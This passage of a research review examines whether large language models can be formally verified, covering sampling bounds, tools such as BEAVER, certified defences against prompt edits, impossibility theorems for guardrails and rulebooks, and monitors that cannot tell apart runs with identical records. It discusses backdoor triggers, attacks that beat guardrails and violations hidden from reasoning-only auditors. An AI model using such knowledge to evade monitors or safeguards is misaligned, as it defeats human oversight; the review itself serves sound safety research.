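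A random sample of requests would almost never contain a hidden trigger, such as the phrase that set off misaligned answers in Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned model. An attacker who knows the phrase can still use it every time.

Khosravi and Huo's unfavourable orders do not test for this either, because they rearrange existing questions and include no new ones written to defeat the system. An attacker could look for questions on which all five attempts give the same wrong answer, which would break the assumption that confident answers fail less often.

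An auditor could instead hire attackers and count each attacker's whole campaign as a single trial. If 300 independent campaigns all failed, the 3/n bound would limit the success rate of similar campaigns to 1%. But that limit would hold only for attackers with the same skill, time and tools. It would also stop holding once someone published a working attack, because other users could copy it and their attempts would no longer be independent.

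## What can be proved about large language models

Unlike sampling, a proof over a region of inputs can rule out even the rarest failures within that region. Large language models are much harder to verify this way than small networks, and their size is only one reason.

### Prompts and distances

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, prompts of length 100. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one, because the model could fail on any prompt left untested. The verifier therefore needs some structure that lets it handle many prompts together.

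Distance provides that structure for pictures. A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A verifier can therefore define a small box around a prompt's vectors and bound the output for every point in the box. But almost none of those points correspond to text, and the nearest real prompts may lie outside the box.

Distance is also a poor guide to meaning. Adding "not" to "you may take this medicine with alcohol" reverses the advice, while a faithful paraphrase can change every word. Changes that barely affect meaning can also have a large effect on a model's output. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that replacing a single word with a dictionary synonym changed the next token predicted by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in 21% of cases.

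### Attention and Lipschitz constants

Language models are transformers, networks whose *attention* layers let each token draw information from other tokens. In standard dot-product attention, the output at position i is a weighted average:

fᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d)

The layer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, where q and k each have d entries. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

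The reason is visible when each token is a single number x and all the learned weights equal 1. Token j then gets a weight proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). At xᵢ = 0, all N tokens get equal weight, and fᵢ changes with xᵢ at the rate

(variance of the inputs) + 1/N

The variance has no upper limit, so the slope has none either. For example, with inputs 0, 100 and −100, the output at the first token is 0. Changing the first input to 0.01 raises the output to about 57.5.

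The constant is finite if the inputs stay within a fixed radius. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this restriction as harmless in practice, because a finite vocabulary has finitely many token vectors. But the constant can be very large, since the known bounds grow with input size and, as Luo and colleagues report, with sequence length.

Many models also rescale each vector to a standard size before attention, a step known as LayerNorm. This keeps attention's inputs bounded, but it requires dividing by the standard deviation of the vector's entries, and the verifier may be unable to rule out a standard deviation near zero. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) passed simple intervals through this step in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, the resulting ranges were about 10¹⁵ wide.

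Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer that has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs. It weights tokens by the squared distance between query and key, and computes both with the same matrix. For N tokens, the bound on this constant grows roughly as √N log N. A developer would have to train a new model with this layer. Agarwal and colleagues object to global Lipschitz limits in general because such limits keep attention from focusing sharply on a few tokens, which many tasks require.

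### Long replies and vague properties

A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a change to the prompt or the weights alters the next-token distribution by at most η in total variation distance, whatever the text so far. The distribution of n-token replies can then change by as much as

1 − (1 − η)ⁿ

With η = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, this is 63%. A bound for a single token has to be extremely tight to limit the change in a page of text.

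The verifier also needs a condition that a program can check. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *BEAVER* that properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification. "Not deceptive" is even harder to specify, because it depends on more than the model's words. For example, "I found no faults in this code" is deceptive if the model did find faults. A specification would therefore have to define what the model had found in terms of its internal numbers. Researchers instead prove claims about properties they can compute, such as a toxicity classifier's score or the absence of certain strings. Any mistake in the classifier carries over to the guarantee.

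### One prompt at a time

Existing proofs cover a single prompt, a finite set of prompts, a neighbourhood around a prompt, or all prompts. Even a single prompt can require a proof, because a model usually chooses tokens at random and so can give an enormous number of different replies.

BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, bounds the probability that a reply passes a given check. It keeps a tree of partial replies with their exact probabilities. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved reply. If the reply is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it is finished, BEAVER applies the check. At any time,

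lower bound = total probability of finished replies that pass

upper bound = 1 − total probability of finished replies that fail

Suppose the check forbids revealing an email address, and BEAVER has found harmless replies with a total probability of 0.63 and replies that reveal an address with a total of 0.16. The chance of passing is between 0.63 and 0.84, because the remaining 0.21 belongs to replies that could still pass or fail. The method reads probabilities from the running model and does not analyse its weights, so it avoids the problems with attention.

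Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models, the largest being Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks: revealing email addresses, completing code insecurely and producing toxic text. Replies had at most 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the others. Each prompt in the code and toxicity tasks took about two minutes on one GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model.

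A prompt counts as risky if the chance of a violation is above 10% and safe otherwise. For Llama 3.3, BEAVER found 155 risky and 25 safe code prompts and left 120 undecided. For toxicity, it found 279 risky prompts and one safe prompt. The prompts combined difficult requests with hostile instructions, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds for toxicity was 22 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Bounds this wide can show that a model often fails but cannot certify that a failure is rare.

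BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. The sampling method adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct replies it draws, so it gains nothing from a repeated reply. The 3/n bound would be a stronger baseline. If 30 sampled replies of 32 tokens are all clean, the violation rate is at most 10% with 95% confidence, and generating them takes 960 runs of the model. BEAVER averaged 447 to 595 runs on toxicity for four of the five models, and its bounds have no sampling error.

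Wadhwa and colleagues also drew prompts at random from a large collection of hostile ones and verified each. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts in the collection are risky for every model. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but in the detailed results the lower bound is as low as 27% for code and 14% for toxicity.

Another experiment tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed these violations.

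*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes text generation as a chain of states with a probability for each transition. A standard program called a *model checker* then calculates the chance that the text has a certain property at some point, or throughout. The paper's tool, LLMCHECKER, handled models with up to 7 billion parameters and continuations of 2 to 10 tokens. It took more than 13 hours to find a 3.65% chance that Mistral-7B would use a male term within five tokens after the opening "The player won because".

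LLMCHECKER follows only the most likely tokens. In the Mistral test, it kept tokens at each step until they covered 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 15 tokens. After five steps, the texts it kept may cover only a third of the total probability, or less if the 15-token limit applied. The 3.65% is therefore a lower bound, and a result of zero would not prove that the model never uses a male term. BEAVER also discards unlikely tokens, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so its bounds remain valid.

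### A finite set of prompts

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved properties of a network the size of GPT-2 on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The task was to close a quotation with the correct mark, single or double. Somani first removed the network's normalisation steps and replaced the attention heads the task needed with short programs. The part of the network left to perform the task had only three connections.

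The proof shows that this part chooses the same mark as a reference program on all 1,280 prompts, and that the choice stays the same if each number in the last internal vector changes by up to 0.01. The full set of checks took 67 seconds. Running the network on every prompt would establish the first result, but the second needs a proof because it covers infinitely many internal values.

The guarantee compares only the two quotation marks, so the network might still score a third token higher. It also applies only to the rebuilt network, not the original. Somani gives a counterexample outside the set. On a similar task with brackets, no small part of the network was enough, and an exact result required all 144 attention heads.

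### Neighbourhoods in vector space

Zhang, Huang and colleagues come closest to applying ordinary network verification to a pretrained language model. Their method follows a set of possible vectors through GPT-2 and uses facts about attention that older verifiers discard, such as the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. If we consider each range separately, the first two weights could tie at 0.5. But the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, so the second can be at most 0.3, and the first is always the largest.

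In GPT-2's second layer, Zhang, Huang and colleagues' method certified which token gets the most attention in 48% of cases, compared with 27% for intervals and 0.2% for CROWN, a linear method that works well on many small networks. For the model's output, it certified that the predicted token stayed ahead of its 19 closest rivals for 45 of 50 prompts, but ahead of the full vocabulary for only 20. Each prompt took about 18 seconds. On a GPT-2 version with 355 million parameters, the method certified attention in the second layer only, in 41% of cases, and took about 45 minutes per prompt.

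Beyond the first layer, the method relies on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and then enlarged by a safety factor, so the results are not a proof, although the paper describes them as sound. The permitted change in each number is also only 3 to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token, so the neighbourhood around a prompt contains no other prompt.

Ladner and Althoff use larger regions meant to contain all versions of a sentence with synonyms swapped in. They ask whether a simpler network, which researchers use to interpret a layer through human-readable features, stays close to that layer over the whole region. For one GPT-2 layer, special training reduced the proved bound on the difference by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 when the words changed. An auditor who relies on these features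 to spot dangerous requests could therefore miss a reworded one.

These proofs cover one layer at a time. A proof for the whole model would require the possible outputs of each layer to fit inside the region verified for the next. For GPT-2's sixth layer, the verified region is still about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also built each region from sample sentences, without proving that it contains every version of a sentence made by swapping in synonyms.

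### Certified defences against prompt edits

Some defences guarantee a result for real prompts that differ by a limited number of tokens. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues published one in 2024, which Ladner and Althoff cite as an example of how poorly such defences scale. To guard against up to 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt, a filter that detects harmful requests checks the full prompt and the 20 versions made by removing 1 to 20 tokens from the end. The system refuses if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker added at most 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so the system refuses whenever the filter recognises the original as harmful.

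If the added tokens can be anywhere in a 120-token prompt, there are more than 10²² versions to check. The defence can also refuse harmless requests. For example, cutting off the end of "how do I kill a Python process" leaves a more alarming question. The defence offers no protection if the filter fails to recognise the original request as harmful or the attacker rewords it.

Another approach adapts randomised smoothing to text by hiding tokens instead of adding noise. The system makes many copies of a prompt with n tokens, keeps k random tokens in each and takes a vote among the answers. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a copy contains at least one of them with probability

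1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. For 100 tokens with 10 kept and 3 replaced, this is 27%. All other copies are unchanged, so an answer with at least 78% of the vote keeps its majority. If each copy keeps 50 tokens, the probability is 88% and the method cannot certify anything. A tenth of the words may be enough to tell whether a review is positive, but not to follow a detailed instruction.

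*CluCERT* (2025) and *CertMoE* (2026) develop smoothing certificates for language models, with *CertMoE* covering models that send each token through only some of their parts. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) instead considers random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. These changes shift the average output of a model's components, and correcting the shift, which requires no retraining, increases the share of examples that can be certified. Such changes are closer to ordinary drift than attacks are, but the certificates apply only if the changes follow the assumed random pattern.

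### Compact proofs for all prompts

A proof can cover every prompt when the model is very small. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They shortened their proofs about these models by using *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output.

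There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, such lists. Running a model on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models. Inspection showed that the models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the numbers they attend to, and that a number's position in the list hardly matters.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. It checks only lists that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the model answers correctly on every such list that can be formed from a given list, it also answers correctly on the given list. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that make more use of how the model works are shorter still, at about 2²¹ operations,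 but the best of them guarantees an average accuracy of only about 70%.

The number of steps in the 95.3% proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the prompt length. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the proof takes about 10¹⁸ steps, compared with 10⁴⁷⁰ for checking every possible prompt. But the argument works only for a single attention layer without the other components of a real language model.

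The parts of a model that nobody can explain are the main obstacle to proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues replaced three matrices with simple approximations, each with a small error. In the real model the errors largely cancelled, but for the proof they had to assume that the errors reinforced one another. This made the error bound orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. They suggest accepting arguments about typical errors instead of worst-case ones, although such arguments would no longer be proofs.

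Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proves accuracy bounds for networks that combine elements of mathematical groups, such as the rearrangements of four or five objects. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains, with a formal proof, how a ReLU layer contributes to addition on a clock face. The transformers in the original 2024 work had no such layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a small part of a network agrees with the whole over a continuous region of inputs, but its experiments use vision models.

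### From transformers to automata

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a *weighted automaton*, a machine with finitely many states and a numerical weight for each move between them. Established algorithms can compare such machines and check their properties over texts of any length.

The first step of the conversion rewrites one attention layer as a network that reads tokens in order and keeps running totals. The published formulas divide by the total weight twice and make the starting state depend on the last token, which the network has not yet read. Both errors look fixable, the second by keeping separate totals for each possible last token. The second step builds a table of the network's output for every combination of beginning and ending up to a chosen length, then finds a small automaton that approximately reproduces the table.

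The table becomes far too large with a real vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings are up to two tokens each, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer.

They also propose a test that uses sampled replies to decide whether a model's output distribution is within a distance ε of a reference automaton's. An auditor could use such a test to measure drift without access to the weights. But under the theorem, the test must accept every distance just below ε and reject every distance just above it, which no finite sample can do reliably. A valid test needs a gap between the largest distance it must accept and the smallest it must reject. The number of samples needed also grows almost in proportion to the number of possible replies, which is about 10⁴⁷ for ten tokens.

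### Which proofs would limit drift

| Method | Largest model | Prompts covered | Behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | 70 billion parameters | One | Chance that a short reply passes a check |
| LLMCHECKER | 7 billion parameters | One | Properties of the likeliest continuations |
| Somani | GPT-2 size, rebuilt | 1,280 | Choice between two quotation marks |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | 124 million parameters for the output | A neighbourhood with no other prompt in it | Next token |
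| Voting over shortened prompts | Any size | Prompts with a few replaced tokens | An answer from a fixed list |
| Gross, Agrawal and colleagues | One attention layer | All | Average accuracy on one task |
| Agarwal and colleagues | None tested | All, up to a set length | Output distribution |

A proof for one prompt can measure the effect of a model update on that prompt. Suppose BEAVER bounds the chance of a violation between 2 and 5% for the approved model and between 20 and 30% for its successor. The chance has risen by 15 to 28 percentage points, and sampling error cannot explain the increase. The update could still have changed behaviour on prompts that nobody verified.

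Verifying a finite set of prompts offers much more protection if the deployed system accepts no others. A form with fixed options might generate 10,000 different prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues verified 300 in under 25 minutes by running 32 at once, so 10,000 would take about 14 hours. After that, as long as the model stayed the same, the violation rate could not exceed the highest bound for any single prompt, whichever options customers chose. This protection disappears once users can type freely or the system adds stored memories to the prompt.

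The regions of vector space that neighbourhood proofs cover are too small to contain any rewordings of familiar requests, though larger regions could. Token-edit certificates do cover other real prompts, but only those that differ from the original by at most three words. A customer's question about a new product would differ by far more, so the certificate would not cover it.

New topics and accumulated memories can add text that no auditor has seen, so only a proof for all prompts would cover them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal verification methods so far handle only small networks, but predicts that progress will make individual properties provable for models with billions of parameters.

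## General impossibility results and replies to them

Some researchers argue that theorems about computation rule out a general certificate of safe behaviour, however good verifiers become. Whether this matters to an auditor depends on which task each theorem shows to be impossible.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. The theorem covers any property, such as never outputting a password, that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which a computer can check by counting.

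The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program. If one did, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

The step from there to Rice's theorem is short, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) shows in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program has property P. Assume that a program that never answers lacks P (if it has P, use the opposite property instead), and choose a program Q that has P. To find out whether a program M stops on input w, write a new program that

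1. runs M on w and ignores the result, then
2. behaves exactly like Q.

If M stops, the new program behaves like Q and has P. If M runs forever, the new program never produces an output and lacks P. A checker that could decide whether the new program has P would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

The theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and is always right about every program, but it allows one that sometimes returns "don't know". The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. A neural network with fixed weights performs a fixed number of steps on an input of a given size, so it always stops. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the theorem's setting, although its computers are finite too.

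### Guardrails and unprovable statements

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies this idea to guardrails, the filters and rules meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that any fixed set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt. It concluded that developers must keep searching for weaknesses.

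The argument has three premises:

- The policy blocks infinitely many prompts. Anyone can make a harmful prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
- A checker accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof.
- The statement to prove about a blocked prompt x is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", for some number n.

There are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Now consider a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which it finds a proof of the statement. Apart from the number n, its code is fixed. If the fixed part takes 100,000 bits and n is a million, which takes 20 bits to write down, the program has 100,020 bits. If the search succeeded, this program would output a prompt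 that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits. So the search never succeeds, and the checker cannot prove any of these true statements.

This reasoning, which Vassilev takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is valid for unlimited prompts. But the unprovable statements concern the length of the shortest program that could output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. Suppose a system accepts 100 approved requests and refuses everything else. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet no harmful prompt gets through. The theorem therefore does not show that every set of guardrails can fail.

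Vassilev extends the argument to real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. The proof has two cases, and in one of them the statement about program length is false, so it is not an unprovable truth. Because these models can receive only finitely many prompts, a table listing the right verdict for each would also be a perfect guardrail, though it would be far too large to build.

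The conclusion may still be right about chatbots that accept free text. Vassilev's example is a request to show how people break banks' encryption, which could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. The tests in which adaptive attacks beat most of 12 published defences are also better evidence for the conclusion than the theorem is.

### Finite rulebooks

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. The theorem assumes that

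- the programs can express any computation and may run forever,
- the rules concern only what a program visibly does,
- every verdict rests on finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

Under these assumptions, no pair of rulebooks can classify every program correctly for any of three simple rules. The table shows whether a single rulebook could cover all the violations or all the compliant programs.

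| Rule | All violations | All compliant programs |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged within a fixed time limit | Yes | Yes, but slowly |

If a program opens the safe, the number of steps it takes is evidence that anyone can check by running the program that long. But no finite record shows that a program will never open the safe. Some violations of confidentiality cannot be proved either, because when one of the two runs being compared has published a line and the other has published nothing, the second may only be slower.

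Even a simple program can be one that nobody can currently certify. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when the paper appeared in November 2026.

The theorem also shows how to find a safe program that a given rulebook misses. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound rulebook cannot permit this program, because the program would then open the safe. The search therefore never succeeds and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe even though the rulebook does not permit it. The program is slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence. Adding a rule that permits it creates a new rulebook, which misses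 another safe program.

A gatekeeper can check a program's behavior within a time limit by running it until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a check that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives before the limit is wrong.

Such programs seem rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Trial runs of 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, runs of 32 steps missed 0.2%, and runs of 128 steps missed none. But random programs are a poor guide to code from an AI assistant, and Pérez-Acle does not estimate how often deployed agents would cause the problem.

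A limit on drift has the same form as the rule about the safe, since behaviour must never pass a certain point. If a deployment has no end date and the system can run arbitrary programs, an auditor can confirm any breach that appears in a finite record, but no rulebook can clear every system that will stay within the limit.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a check of an artificial general intelligence can also cover its next version. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can perform any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. It concludes that such a system can keep an automatic certificate only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

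The argument treats self-change as a fixed rule that turns each program into a successor. It assumes that

- the successor's behaviour depends only on the present program's behaviour, not on the wording of its code,
- the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one,
- a program that never answers counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

When programs are changed, some keep their status as safe or unsafe and others lose it. Whether a program keeps its status is a behavioural property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will preserve it.

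Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe will remain safe. This does not follow, because knowing that the system is safe now may make the question easy, as it does in the paper's own example. There, a program is safe if it answers every input, and its successor answers at most input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so a checker that always predicts a loss of safety is right about every safe program.

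*The Ineliminable Anchor* has a sounder proof of a similar claim. It describes a system that pursues the approved goal while simulating some program, one instruction at a time. If the program stops, the system switches permanently to another goal. Predicting whether the system will ever switch therefore means predicting whether the program will stop, and no algorithm can do that for every program. But an auditor can find out whether the system switches within any fixed number of steps by running the simulation for that long.

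Both arguments rule out a general method that covers all such systems in advance. An auditor can still examine each new version before it goes into use. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this is possible in principle for a single finite system, but points out that unless the system pauses during the check, the new version runs uncertified. Developers can also restrict the permitted changes. If the update rule can never make a safe system unsafe, the theorem does not apply.

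### Two runs with the same record

The theorems above concern checkers that may have all the relevant facts but cannot always work out the answer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* also considers a monitor that lacks a fact. Its argument has three premises:

- Two possible runs leave exactly the same record of inputs, internal states, outputs and logs, but only one of them has drifted from the owner's goal.
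- The monitor uses nothing except the record.
- To certify the absence of drift, the monitor has to be right about every possible run.

The monitor receives the same record in both cases, so it gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of them. Adding computing power or more monitors that read the same record does not help.

The paper's example is a coding agent whose task is to update service A. The agent sends the update to an alias, a name such as "production" that another system translates into an address. The alias leads to service A in one run and to service B in the other. The agent's program, its instructions and every response it receives are the same in both runs. Its log records a successful update both times, but in the second run the agent has changed the wrong service.

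The remedy is information that differs between the two runs, such as an authenticated identity from the service that received the update. *The Ineliminable Anchor* states that, in general, a correct verdict is possible exactly when no two runs with the same record and the same extra information require different verdicts. Once the agent's record includes the authenticated identity, a program can do the checking.

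Anyone applying the argument to a deployment has to show that such a pair of runs exists there. If the agent's interface could reach only service A, the first premise would be false. Even where the premise holds, an auditor can make a statistical claim. If the alias leads to the wrong service in one deployment in 1,000, and drift can happen no other way, a monitor that always reports "no drift" is right 99.9% of the time. But to estimate how often the alias leads to the wrong service, somebody has to check it in a sample of deployments, which again requires information from outside the record.

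### Proofs about particular systems

An impossibility theorem about all programs still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program with no instruction to open a safe will never open it. Pérez-Acle applied sound checks of this kind to all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small test language. The checks certified 98.2% of the programs as safe and made no mistakes. For confidentiality, they certified 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification was known.

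Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only finitely many inputs, so a system could behave well on those and badly on all others. This is true of testing, but a verifier that reads a program or a network's weights can use methods such as interval bounds, which cover every input in a continuous region with one short calculation.

Another reply relies on real systems being finite. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers could restrict AI systems to machines that always stop, which would make alignment decidable. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee across all finite hardware configurations remains undecidable. That is correct if the configurations can be any size, but an auditor who sets a maximum size has only finitely many to consider. Questions about the behavior of a fixed network with finitely many possible inputs are also decidable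 in principle.

Finite memory may not help much in practice. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, and Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct checker would need roughly that many steps for some programs. Verifying neural networks is also NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely.

Developers can make systems easier to check by refusing whatever they cannot prove safe. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs that it can prove safe. In *proof-carrying code*, each program must come with its own proof. Pérez-Acle describes the general aim as a checkable list that contains everything the checker must allow and nothing it must refuse. The list may leave out other safe programs.

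Such a list can leave out a larger share of safe systems as the systems become more complex. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine with three, four or five states in a simple model. A list of machines with no forbidden action anywhere in their description included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

Pérez-Acle also recommends writing rules about a program's visible actions, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can prove that the program complied with such a rule, and nothing the program does later can undo that proof. But this works only for a limited number of inputs. Requiring the statement for every possible input raises the same difficulty as requiring an answer to every request.

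None of these replies answers the argument about identical records. A proof that the coding agent sends updates only to the alias "production" would be valid in both runs. To cover the outcome, the proof would also need a premise about what the alias points to.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for including such premises comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It combines three components:

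- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide this level of assurance, and compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

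Each component can be weak or strong. The world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or an abstraction proved correct from the laws of physics. Specifications range from people's intuitive judgments to a complete formal account of everything humans might want. The proposal does not require the strongest version of each. If the task is to translate a program from one language to another, for example, the specification is mainly that both versions do the same thing, and the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

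Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This avoids overstating the guarantee but may leave it weak. With ε = 0.001, the probability is only 37% over 1,000 steps. Someone must also justify the value of ε for future conditions, which is as hard as forecasting how far inputs will shift.

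They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because a planner can choose plans that work despite gaps in its knowledge, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The planner's knowledge may also exist only in a form that nobody can inspect.

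Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things that people might do and proving safety for all of them. The proof does not require accurately predicting what any one person will do, but a large set makes most useful actions impossible to certify. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car is guaranteed not to hit anyone only if it drives very slowly or stops.

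A further objection is that harm has no precise definition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user and the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrower or deliberately cautious specifications, which they expect AI to help write and criticise. An example of a narrower specification is that a machine that makes DNA cannot produce certain pathogens. The machine could carry a proof of this, and the specification is much easier to define than harm in general.

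Later work has not removed the modelling problem. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that accurate predictions do not by themselves make a world model safe to use. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback, and can persist through updates. A planner that looks for the best predicted outcome may also favour the rare cases in which the model is too optimistic.

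*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier research in which the error introduced by the simplification could be measured. An auditor could include the measured error in the proof, but the error may grow when conditions change. The paper describes a research programme and does not offer a certificate for a deployed system. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with similar aims and has since narrowed them.

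### Proofs found by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to make verification take much less effort, and later developments have supported this part of their proposal. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of research mathematics. Finding such a proof may take a very capable system, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, so an auditor does not have to trust the AI that found it.

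A proof checker can be far simpler than the system whose proof it checks, and it rejects a wrong proof regardless of that system's ability or intentions. This weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must be equally general and therefore equally hard to certify.

Rice's theorem still applies, because an AI that searches for proofs is itself an algorithm. Such a system cannot settle every question about every program, but it can settle many that people could not. For example, if an AI proved Goldbach's conjecture, the gatekeeper could clear Pérez-Acle's program.

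A better prover helps certify a neural network only if the property is true and has a proof of manageable length. No prover can certify a network that has a counterexample in the region being checked. The work on compact proofs suggests that some parts of a trained model behave well for no reason that anyone can state briefly, so there may be no short proof to find.

A prover also works only with the statement it is given. For the coding agent, it could prove that every update goes to the alias, but not that the alias points to service A. Someone has to supply that fact and check that the formal statement matches what the owner wants. AI can draft both the specification and the world model, but a valid proof does not show that either is correct.

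The gain is likely to be greatest for the ordinary software around a model. Suppose a bank's agent can transfer money only through a small program that requires a second person's approval for large amounts. The rule is short, and the program is far simpler than the model. A proof that the program enforces the rule would hold whatever the model does and however often its weights change, as long as no transfer can bypass the program and nobody can forge an approval.

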